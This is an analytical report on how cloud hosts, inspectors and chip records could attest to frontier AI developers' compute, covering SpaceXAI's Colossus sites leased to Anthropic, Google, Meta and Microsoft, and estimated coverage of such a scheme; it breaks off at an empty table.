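Colossus is a pair of computing sites in the Memphis area that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built to train its Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in early 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI owns and runs the chips, so no outside host can say how much compute it used to train Grok. Since May 2026, SpaceX has also rented part of Colossus to Anthropic, which makes it the host of those machines, as Amazon and CoreWeave are of the machines they rent out.

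### One company from the power plant to the model

Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e, 80% more computing capacity than New Carlisle. It had 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Colossus 1, which started up in September 2024, has 340 MW and 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

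SpaceXAI also generates electricity for Colossus 2. Cleanview reports that SpaceXAI bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and sends power from there to the data center. The power readings would therefore come from SpaceXAI itself, whereas at Abilene they would come from Crusoe, which does not own the chips. An auditor looking for outside evidence would probably have to start with Nvidia's sales records and the gas deliveries to the turbines.

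The owner's public statements are a poor substitute. In January 2026 Musk exaggerated Colossus 2's capacity, announcing that it had reached 1 GW. Satellite images from Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

### The agreements with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic badly needed compute in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive said it had planned for tenfold yearly growth but was growing at an 80-fold rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6 it agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

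Google followed in June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, starting in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists both Anthropic and Google as SpaceX's customers. It is unclear which site Google's chips are in.

Anthropic's agreements changed a lot within a few months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October.

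| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's filing, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total, with terms ending in 2029 | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

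The two filings don't contradict each other, because the companies signed new agreements and amended old ones between May and October. The current terms are public only because the tenant disclosed them. SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator that it did not have to file the contracts, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since June. SpaceX reported in its third-quarter accounts that "Customer B" had provided 34.5% of its revenue, and Bloomberg later identified the customer as Anthropic.

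It is unclear from the payments how many chips Anthropic has. The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs, which works out to roughly $3,800 per GPU per month. Google's price comes to about $8,400, perhaps because its chips are newer. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs at the June price, or about 370,000 at Google's.

The higher figure is hard to believe. If each chip at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100e, the site had roughly 590,000 GPUs in November, and the two sites together had about 810,000. By the higher figure, Anthropic would have had almost all of them, with nothing left for Grok. The true number is probably closer to 370,000, although SpaceX is still adding chips. Even 370,000 would be almost half of the GPUs at Colossus.

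### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

SpaceX told investors that the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In a post reproduced in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

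*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a less flattering account that Bloomberg published in June. SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and had run into delays in the traffic between them. The network at Colossus 1 was aging, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. Constantin concludes that SpaceX had no surplus capacity and rented out the site because it couldn't make it work for its own models.

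These accounts can be reconciled. The chips in a large training run work in sync, so slow chips or a slow network delay the whole run. A site with old links and mixed chips is therefore poorly suited to such a run, and it may well have gone underused once a better site opened. Serving a model is less affected by these problems because each request needs only a small group of machines, and an operator can build each group from one kind of chip.

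Anthropic's stated plan fits this. Anthropic promised in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the new capacity would directly improve service for Claude Pro and Max subscribers. The Deep Dive reports that the chips Anthropic added at Colossus 2 would also go mainly to serving subscribers.

But nobody has attested to that use. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) includes nearly the same sentence about subscribers, presenting it as Anthropic's plan rather than something SpaceXAI had observed. It also advertises the cluster as suitable for training. If Anthropic trained on all of Colossus 1 at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over five days. The network problems would slow a single run of that size but would matter much less for hundreds of small experiments.

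Even if Anthropic uses Colossus in Memphis only to serve users, the deal can increase its training elsewhere. At Project Rainier in Indiana, it reportedly paused training during the day, when customers needed the chips. If Colossus serves some of those customers, Anthropic can keep training there during the day.

### What SpaceXAI could confirm about Anthropic

SpaceXAI could support a capacity claim about as well as CoreWeave can. It could provide a list of Anthropic's machines, which an auditor could compare with Nvidia's sales records. Anthropic could also check the list, because it knows which machines it can log in to.

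Colossus 1 is also a good site for a usage claim, because Anthropic rents all of it. According to Cleanview, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 MW to the site in May 2025, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. If the site now gets most of its electricity from the grid, the utility's meter could provide a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic or xAI.

Colossus 2 is more difficult. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users, so a site-wide meter would combine their usage. SpaceXAI would need readings for each hall or rack and dated records of who had which machines. It probably has both, for the same reasons as Amazon.

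It is unclear how much SpaceXAI can see inside the machines. As at CoreWeave, that depends largely on whether the host or the customer supplies the operating system. Google keeps the rights to its models and data under its agreement with SpaceX, but that clause doesn't specify what the host may measure. A tenant at Colossus would want at least as much protection as Amazon's Nitro System offers, because the cluster's operators work for a company that trains a competing model.

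### Why a rival's word is hard to trust

Musk and Amodei both called for a slowdown in September 2026. If their companies made matching promises to limit compute, SpaceXAI would be bound by the same deal as the tenant it was reporting on. It would have reasons both to overstate and to understate the tenant's compute use.

SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, so it could gain from overstating Anthropic's usage. Anthropic would then appear to have broken its promise, and might lose customers or face restrictions from a regulator. To dispute the report convincingly, Anthropic might have to reveal more about its work than it wants a rival to know.

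SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, which gives it a reason to underreport Anthropic's usage. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion a quarter, and SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion. A limit that forced Anthropic to give up chips could cost SpaceX a lot of revenue, so OpenAI would have good reason to doubt a reassuring statement from SpaceX. OpenAI might also suspect a deal in which SpaceXAI overlooks some of Anthropic's usage and Anthropic keeps quiet about any SpaceXAI usage it notices.

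Outsiders can't tell which of the two motives is stronger in a given month, so they can't rely on them to cancel out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have similar conflicts of interest as hosts, but their cloud businesses serve many customers who would be alarmed by a false report, while SpaceX has only a few large customers.

If Anthropic controls the software, the best measurements of chip activity come from Anthropic, and SpaceXAI can't fully check them. SpaceXAI could reasonably refuse to attest to anything beyond power draw and the chip-hours it made available.

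If SpaceXAI and Anthropic both had to sign the same count of chips and hours, SpaceXAI couldn't invent a violation without Anthropic objecting. The two companies could still collude, so an auditor would also need Nvidia's records and direct access to the meters.

### Ninety days' notice

SpaceX wanted a contract it could end quickly. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX told the securities regulator it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers, given the shortage of compute, or use it for its own models. Musk also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. It is unclear whether the contracts contain such a clause, but SpaceX won't need one once the initial periods end. In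 its *Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX told investors that Musk would control shareholder votes and the election of its board, so he could probably decide himself whether to take the compute back.

Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips in 90 days. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, so most of this capacity will presumably arrive later. At the full rate, the SpaceX agreements cost $37 billion a year, compared with the roughly $46 billion Anthropic expects to spend on its firm long-term commitments in the year to September 2027.

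Anthropic can also leave with the same notice, which would cost SpaceX perhaps a third of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first as cheaper capacity becomes available. But while compute is scarce, SpaceX has the stronger position because it can find another tenant more easily than Anthropic can find several hundred thousand GPUs.

This leverage could affect an attestation. If SpaceXAI overstated Anthropic's usage by 10% in February 2027, for example, Anthropic would have to weigh the damage from the report against the risk that a public dispute would end the contract. SpaceXAI could also ask for more detailed data about Anthropic's workloads as a condition of continuing the contract. An attestation scheme could reduce the pressure by letting tenants challenge a report confidentially and having the auditor decide from the original records.

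Ending the contract could also make the compute harder to verify. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1 and used it for Grok, 276,000 H100e would move from Anthropic, which rents it from a host, to SpaceXAI, which has no separate host. Only SpaceXAI could then report the change from its own machine records.

### The tenant's chips and the owner's

Machines in neighboring racks at Colossus 2 can therefore have very different evidence behind them.

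| Chips | Who could attest to capacity | Who could attest to usage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, at Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI, checked against Nvidia's records | SpaceXAI, perhaps with a rough check from the Memphis utility |
| Anthropic's, at Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, checked against Nvidia's records | SpaceXAI, if it meters Anthropic's racks separately |
| SpaceXAI's own, at Colossus 2 | Nvidia, for chips delivered | No host; gas deliveries would give only a rough total for the site |

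SpaceX describes its contracts with Anthropic as cloud services agreements, so a law on cloud providers would probably cover Anthropic's chips. It would not automatically cover Grok's, since SpaceX doesn't rent those to anyone. A change in ownership can also change what the law covers, even if the hardware stays the same. SpaceX has signed a merger agreement with Cursor, and once they merge, Cursor's chips will count as the owner's.

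Tenants can provide some evidence about the owner. Suppose SpaceXAI and Anthropic agree that Anthropic has 600,000 of the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2. That leaves at most 875,000 for SpaceXAI and any other tenants. If both companies had promised to limit their compute, SpaceXAI would want to attribute more chips to Anthropic and Anthropic would want to accept fewer, so a split that both sign is fairly believable.

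The total is much less certain. Because the tenant's share is known, any error in the total carries over in full to the estimate of the owner's share. If Colossus 2 had 10% more capacity than Epoch AI estimates, SpaceXAI's share would be about 1,022,000 H100e instead of 875,000, or 17% more. Neither company would have much reason to point out the error. Subtracting the tenant's share also doesn't show how SpaceXAI uses the rest, and at 40% of peak speed, 875,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours.

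A regulator could require SpaceX to keep the same records for SpaceXAI as for a paying customer, with dated lists of machines and hourly power readings for each rack. SpaceX would still be reporting on itself, but an auditor on site could check that every machine missing from the tenants' lists appeared on SpaceXAI's, and that the power readings for all racks added up to what the site consumed.

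## Google, Meta and Microsoft: developers that host themselves

Google and Microsoft are among the companies best placed to attest to other developers' compute, because they own huge numbers of AI chips and already meter what their cloud customers use. But both train their own models on their own chips, as Meta does. Any statement the three companies made about that training would be a self-report, like SpaceXAI's account of the part of Colossus it keeps for Grok.

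OpenAI and Anthropic started as cloud customers and are now moving some of their work elsewhere, whereas Google had no outside cloud provider to begin with. It launched its first TPU in 2015 and builds most of its own data centers, according to its parent company, Alphabet (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it to others, so the share they use for their own models is smaller.

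### How Google divides its chips

DeepMind, the lab that develops Google's Gemini models, competes for TPUs with the search and cloud businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Alphabet (2025) expected about half of its AI compute to go to the cloud business that year, and in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* it expected just over half to go there in 2026. Alphabet doesn't seem to have published the actual split.

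The cloud half includes some of Google's own AI work, and the other half includes a lot besides DeepMind. The last column of the table is inferred from who pays for the work.

| What the chips do | Alphabet counts it as | Who outside Google has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Run the work of customers who rent chips, such as Anthropic and Meta | Cloud | The customer |
| Serve Gemini to businesses | Mostly cloud | Each business, for its own requests |
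| Serve Gemini to consumers, including in Search | Internal | Nobody |
| Train models and run experiments at DeepMind | Internal | Nobody |
| Choose ads and recommend videos | Internal | Nobody |

Google is a host in the usual sense only for the chips it rents out, and it could attest to Anthropic's capacity on those about as well as Amazon can. Outsiders have to guess DeepMind's share of Google's running fleet, which Epoch AI can only narrow to between about a third and two-thirds.

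It is also unclear whether Alphabet's "half" refers to power, money or computing capacity. If cloud customers get the newest chips, half of the power could provide well over half of the computing capacity.

### Why outsiders can't see the boundary move

Google deliberately moves chips between these uses. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, called the ability to move capacity to where it is needed "incredibly important" and said the company frequently tracks demand to decide whether to reallocate compute.

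When Google reassigns chips, they stay in the same racks. Satellite images of the site don't change, and its power draw may barely change if the chips were already busy. Google doesn't need a new contract or delivery, and no outside customer's bill changes.

Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, according to Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher. Bloomberg reported this in May 2026, after Dai had left to found a startup. An outsider tracking Google's training in 2024 would probably have missed the pause.

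Alphabet's accounts provide weak evidence of how much compute DeepMind uses. They include an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, which came to almost $17 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A sharp rise could mean that DeepMind was using more compute, but it could also come from salaries, data or legal costs.

Google's fleet is so large that a small change in the cloud's share can free enough chips for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. If the cloud's share fell from 50% to 45%, Alphabet could still call it "about half", but Google would have another 170,000 H100e for its own work. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine days.

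Cloud contracts limit how far Google can move the boundary, because Anthropic would notice if chips it was paying for disappeared. As at Colossus 2, an auditor could take the total number of chips from Broadcom's and Nvidia's delivery records and subtract the tenants' chips. But the remainder would combine DeepMind's chips with those Google uses for search, ads and everything else.

### Meta: frontier models and recommendation systems

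Meta had no cloud division as of mid-2026, so nearly all the chips it owns serve its own purposes. These include developing frontier models, which Meta Superintelligence Labs does, and running the recommendation systems that choose the posts and ads people see on its social networks. A promise to slow down frontier AI would presumably not cover the recommendation systems, so anyone checking it would have to be able to tell the two kinds of work apart.

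It is difficult to distinguish training a recommendation system from training a frontier AI model using power and network readings. Many recommendation systems are now large transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and Meta trains its own on thousands of GPUs. An auditor could easily tell the two apart by looking at the data and the code, but Meta would have to grant that access.

Meta's public figures don't settle the split either. In early 2025 Meta forecast that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommendation systems but also things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the spending is for AI and 51% is for the core business. If the core business includes all of the 30% unrelated to AI, that leaves 21% for recommendation systems. This is less than a third of the AI spending, so frontier and other generative AI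 could have received the rest. But Meta's forecast would also be true if recommendation systems took most of the AI spending.

Meta said that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, built in late 2024, would train frontier models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Meta has not explained what the other chips did during that run. Epoch AI doubts that Meta's recommendation teams shared the cluster but doesn't know.

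The sites are much larger now. Epoch AI puts Prometheus, Meta's largest known site, at 676 MW and the equivalent of 770,000 H100 chips in November 2026. If Meta moved a tenth of that computing capacity from recommendation systems to frontier training, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days.

Meta's rented chips would be easier to verify than its own. Besides its deals with CoreWeave, Meta agreed in 2025 to pay Google $10 billion over six years and Nebius $3 billion over five, and reportedly agreed to a $20 billion deal with Oracle. Together with the first large CoreWeave contract, these come to perhaps $7–8 billion a year at the full rate. At Epoch AI's estimate of late-2025 prices, that would be enough to rent 600,000–700,000 H100e, almost as much compute as Prometheus has. Little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025, but these four hosts could eventually attest to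 a substantial part of Meta's frontier compute.

Epoch AI also thinks Meta might begin renting out some of its own chips in 2026. Meta would then need records of which machines each customer had and when, and a regulator could require the same records for Meta Superintelligence Labs, as it could for SpaceXAI.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's design for very large AI data centers. One site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, covers 315 acres, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. Another, in Atlanta, had 636 MW of power and the equivalent of 769,000 H100 chips in November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and the Copilot assistant among the users.

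A dedicated network joins the two sites, and Microsoft plans to connect more. A single training run can therefore use chips in several states, and the power meter at one site may show only part of the job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the network also lets the company allocate different kinds of work dynamically to keep more of its GPUs busy. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* adds that linking the sites spreads their power needs across the grid.

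This flexibility means monthly reports could credit computing to the wrong company. Suppose Microsoft reports that OpenAI had 500,000 H100e in Atlanta last quarter, but Microsoft's own lab used 100,000 of them for eight hours every night, when OpenAI needed fewer. Over 90 days, the lab would get 72 million H100e-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. Only hourly records of who used which machines would show that this work was Microsoft's.

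### Microsoft as host and as developer

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership in April 2026. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. These terms cover where OpenAI sells its products, so "primary" does not indicate how much of OpenAI's training Microsoft hosts.

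For the chips that OpenAI rents, Microsoft is still a host. It can report how many OpenAI has, and OpenAI can confirm the number.

Microsoft's role is less clear when it runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. It keeps a license to those models through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI no longer gets a share of the revenue, so it has much less reason to check how much Microsoft sells, and this part of Microsoft's compute has probably lost an outside check.

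When Microsoft trains its own models, it is a developer reporting on itself. This training probably uses a small part of its compute for now. Epoch AI considers the labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than Microsoft's, and presumes that they use much more compute. Most of what Microsoft could attest to today would therefore concern OpenAI. But its own lab could grow quickly without a new building if Microsoft gave it chips at Fairwater that OpenAI had stopped renting.

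### Who could check them?

One possible remedy is for the cloud division to attest to what the model division uses. Google Cloud could treat DeepMind as a customer, with its own account and a dated list of machines. Google has done something similar before. Bloomberg reported that researchers at Google Brain, a lab that merged with DeepMind in 2023, received credits to buy computing at prices that moved with demand. The cloud division would also have a reason to count carefully, because it can't sell chips that DeepMind is using and had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work in spring 2026.

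Google Cloud and DeepMind are both under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has said that company leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has the compute it needs. If DeepMind exceeded a limit, he could decide whether Google Cloud reported it. Making the executive who signs the report personally liable for false statements would help, but that executive would still work for Pichai.

The cloud division may also be too involved in the decisions it would be reporting. Gardizy and Efrati reported in *Google’s Cloud Unit Gains Key AI Chip Team to Compete With Microsoft* that Google moved its TPU engineers into Google Cloud in 2023. SemiAnalysis guesses in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, recently gained more control over how Google allocates its compute. If so, Google Cloud would partly be attesting to its own choices. Meta would first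 have to create a separate division to do the attesting.

Two hyperscalers could check each other instead. Microsoft's engineers know how a large cluster works, so they would be hard to fool with an implausible log from Google, and they don't answer to Google's management. But each company would depend on the other's report. If Microsoft found a violation at Google, it would expect a harsh inspection in return, so both might prefer not to look very hard. This would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be relying on the reports to decide whether to slow down.

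Inspecting in a ring would weaken this incentive, because no company would inspect its own inspector. Google could inspect Microsoft, Microsoft could inspect Meta, and Meta could inspect Google. Each would still learn how a competitor divides its compute, which is commercially valuable information, and sharing it could raise antitrust problems.

An outside inspector would avoid most of these conflicts. The main difficulty is that the inspector would depend on the company's own software to find out which team had used which chips, since a visit can only confirm that the machines exist.

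Random spot checks could reduce that dependence. The inspector would choose a machine without warning, capture what it was running at that moment and compare this with the company's log. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take up about 0.5% of the computing time on Google's 3.4 million H100e over 90 days. If the inspector chose machines and times at random, in proportion to computing capacity, the chance of at least one check landing on the run would be:

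1 − (1 − 0.00475)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of checks

This reaches 95% at about 630 checks, or seven a day. That is a manageable number, even for a fleet spread over many sites.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes the hidden run when they see it. Google could label it as work on search, or Meta as a recommendation system, so the inspector would need to examine the code and the model as well as the machine's activity. The companies would object to that much more than to a count of chips. They might accept it if the inspector worked on their premises and could take away only the result of each check.

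An inspector is still the best of the three options, and the cloud division could do much of the preparation by keeping the logs. But spot checks can only cover machines on the inspector's list, so the inspector would have to build that list from chip makers' delivery records as well as the company's own records, and ask where any missing chips had gone.

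## How much frontier compute a cloud-based scheme would cover

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly used chips they owned. A scheme that relies on outside hosts could have covered at most about 48% of the compute these five developers used. That limit drops quickly if the scheme has to confirm more than the number of chips.

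### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI estimates how much working compute each developer had for research, training and serving its models, counting both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range | Who ran most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Outside hosts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
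| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 842,000–1,717,000 | Outside hosts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI (2026) builds a model for each developer from power capacity, spending and similar evidence. It runs each model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. The medians add up to 6,127,000 H100e.

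The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity. Epoch AI converted this to H100e by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100e.

The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, and the ceiling would be 44%. This estimate is probably too low, because Anthropic uses many Amazon and Google chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's, and much of its growth may have come late in the year.

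DeepMind's share of Google's chips is the largest unknown. Epoch AI's median estimate is that DeepMind used 46% of the 3.4 million H100e Google had running. The ceiling would be 52% if DeepMind used a third of them and 43% if it used two-thirds. The estimate for SpaceXAI matters much less, since replacing 615,000 H100e with the 635,000 in Epoch AI's detailed model changes the ceiling by less than a percentage point.

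### A ceiling of about half

The ceiling is the share of the total that OpenAI and Anthropic used:

(1,743,000 + 1,190,000) ÷ 6,127,000 ≈ 48%

The ceiling is 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic are at the bottom of their ranges and the other three are at the top, and 64% if the positions are reversed. All five estimates are unlikely to be at these extremes at once. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the ceiling is roughly 39% to 56%.

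Counting some smaller amounts of compute as hosted would raise the 48% ceiling slightly. Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented about 91,000 H100e and that SpaceXAI had about 61,000 in clouds and smaller sites. Including all of these would raise the ceiling to 50%. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, on chips that could be up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's fleet. Including only these chips would raise the ceiling from 48% to about 51%.

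Coverage varies widely between developers. At the end of 2025, outside hosts could have attested to nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, but to at most about 10% of Meta's or SpaceXAI's and probably to none of DeepMind's. If all five agreed to slow down, OpenAI and Anthropic would accept checks that the other three mostly escaped. They might reasonably refuse to sign, even though the scheme would cover half of the compute.

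Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five US hyperscalers. A cloud provider might quote this far higher number, but it includes the chips Meta and Google use themselves and a lot of compute unrelated to frontier developers. The five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

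### From counting chips to identifying workloads

How far coverage falls below 48% depends on which hosts take part and what they have to confirm. The figures below are rough calculations based on Epoch AI's medians, not Epoch AI's own estimates.

| What the scheme requires | Assumption | Compute covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity claims from any host | Hosts supply everything OpenAI and Anthropic use | 2.93 million H100e | 48% |
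| Capacity claims from hyperscalers | OpenAI's direct rentals from CoreWeave drop out | 2.80 million | 46% |
| Rough usage claims from hyperscalers | Each can combine its machine records with power readings | 2.80 million | 46% |
| Usage claims based on chip activity | Hyperscalers can't read it at Project Rainier or Abilene, but can for between half and all of the rest | 0.98–1.95 million | 16–32% |
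| Workload claims based on power and network traffic | Patterns at Rainier and Abilene reliably distinguish training from serving | 0.85 million | 14% |
| Workload claims based on the host's own service records | The host serves the developer's model to customers itself | 0.12 million | 2% |

Limiting the scheme to hyperscalers would have left out little frontier compute in 2025. CoreWeave, which that limit would exclude, earned about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI almost certain to be the customer that provided 20% of it, or about $400 million. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's range of contract prices, that would pay for about 130,000 H100e over the quarter. Anthropic did not start renting from CoreWeave until 2026.

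The loss could be larger if only the company that runs the machines may report on them. Microsoft probably rented about 300,000 H100e from CoreWeave at the same price. If Microsoft passed all of them on to OpenAI, hyperscalers would have operated only 41% of frontier compute. Leaving out Oracle would also reduce coverage, since Abilene already had about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A scheme limited to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have covered at most 42%.

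The drop from rough to precise usage claims is much less certain. It assumes that Amazon can't read the chips' own counters at its Indiana and Mississippi campuses, where Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000–700,000 H100e, and that Oracle can't read them at Abilene. Little is public about what Microsoft and Google can read on the machines they rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the range includes anywhere from half to all of those machines. If Anthropic agreed to let Amazon collect hourly totals, Amazon could raise the figure for precise claims without installing new chips.

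The 14% estimate for workload claims based on power and traffic is optimistic even though it counts only large dedicated clusters, because Anthropic reportedly switches some Rainier chips between training and serving within a day. A host can be confident about the workload only when it serves the developer's model itself, as Amazon does through Bedrock. Bedrock used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Including Microsoft's similar service for OpenAI's models would raise the share of frontier compute covered this way from 2% to as much as 8%, but all of this compute serves customers, so covering it would not reveal any training.

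### The five largest sites

Data on individual sites provide a partial check, because Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements instead of from developers' total power or spending. In late November 2026, the five largest sites by computing capacity were:

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
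| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Likely OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

The capacity figures come from Epoch AI, and most of the information about who uses each site comes from its list of sites. Of the combined 4,851,000 H100e, Oracle and Amazon host about 38% for outside developers. If OpenAI uses all of Fairwater Atlanta, the hosted share rises to about 54%. The 48% ceiling for 2025 lies between these two shares.

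Microsoft makes such a difference because nobody has published how it divides the Atlanta site. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users. If Microsoft's own lab used a third of the chips, the hosted share would be 48% instead of 54%.

Colossus 2 has the same problem on a larger scale. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes doesn't specify how much Anthropic rents at each Colossus site. The more plausible estimate from Anthropic's payments is about 370,000 GPUs in total, which would put about 140,000 at Colossus 2. That is roughly 350,000 H100e, which would bring the hosted share of the five sites to 61% if OpenAI also used all of Atlanta.

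A single expansion can move these percentages by several points. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The update later that month lowered Oracle and Amazon's share from 41% to 38%, although neither company had lost any chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

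The five largest sites probably make a cloud-based scheme look better than it is. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but none of its sites is in the top five because it spreads its chips over many locations. Epoch AI's June 2026 list includes 17 Google sites, the largest with about 310,000 H100e. The top five make up only 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. In September, its list covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

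### Coverage in 2027 and 2028

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, which will raise coverage by increasing the share of frontier compute used by developers that rent. But they are also leasing more sites directly, which will lower coverage because part of their growth won't involve cloud providers.

Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's to grow about threefold. If the other three developers grow as fast as the world, OpenAI and Anthropic will have 55% of frontier compute at the end of 2026. The projections below hold that share constant through 2028. They therefore depend on how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity has no outside host:

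coverage = 55% × (1 − share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity under direct leases)

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's forecast total capacity as 5 GW at the end of 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have only 7–8 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI forecast that its own capacity would be a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW, and 30 GW by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 12 GW to 30 GW would give OpenAI about 16 GW in 2028. With the higher figures for Anthropic and 5.5 GW for OpenAI in 2026, the two companies would together have 10.5 GW at the end of 2026, 21.5 GW in 2027 and about 31 GW in 2028.

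| Assumption about direct leases | Coverage, end of 2027 | Coverage, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
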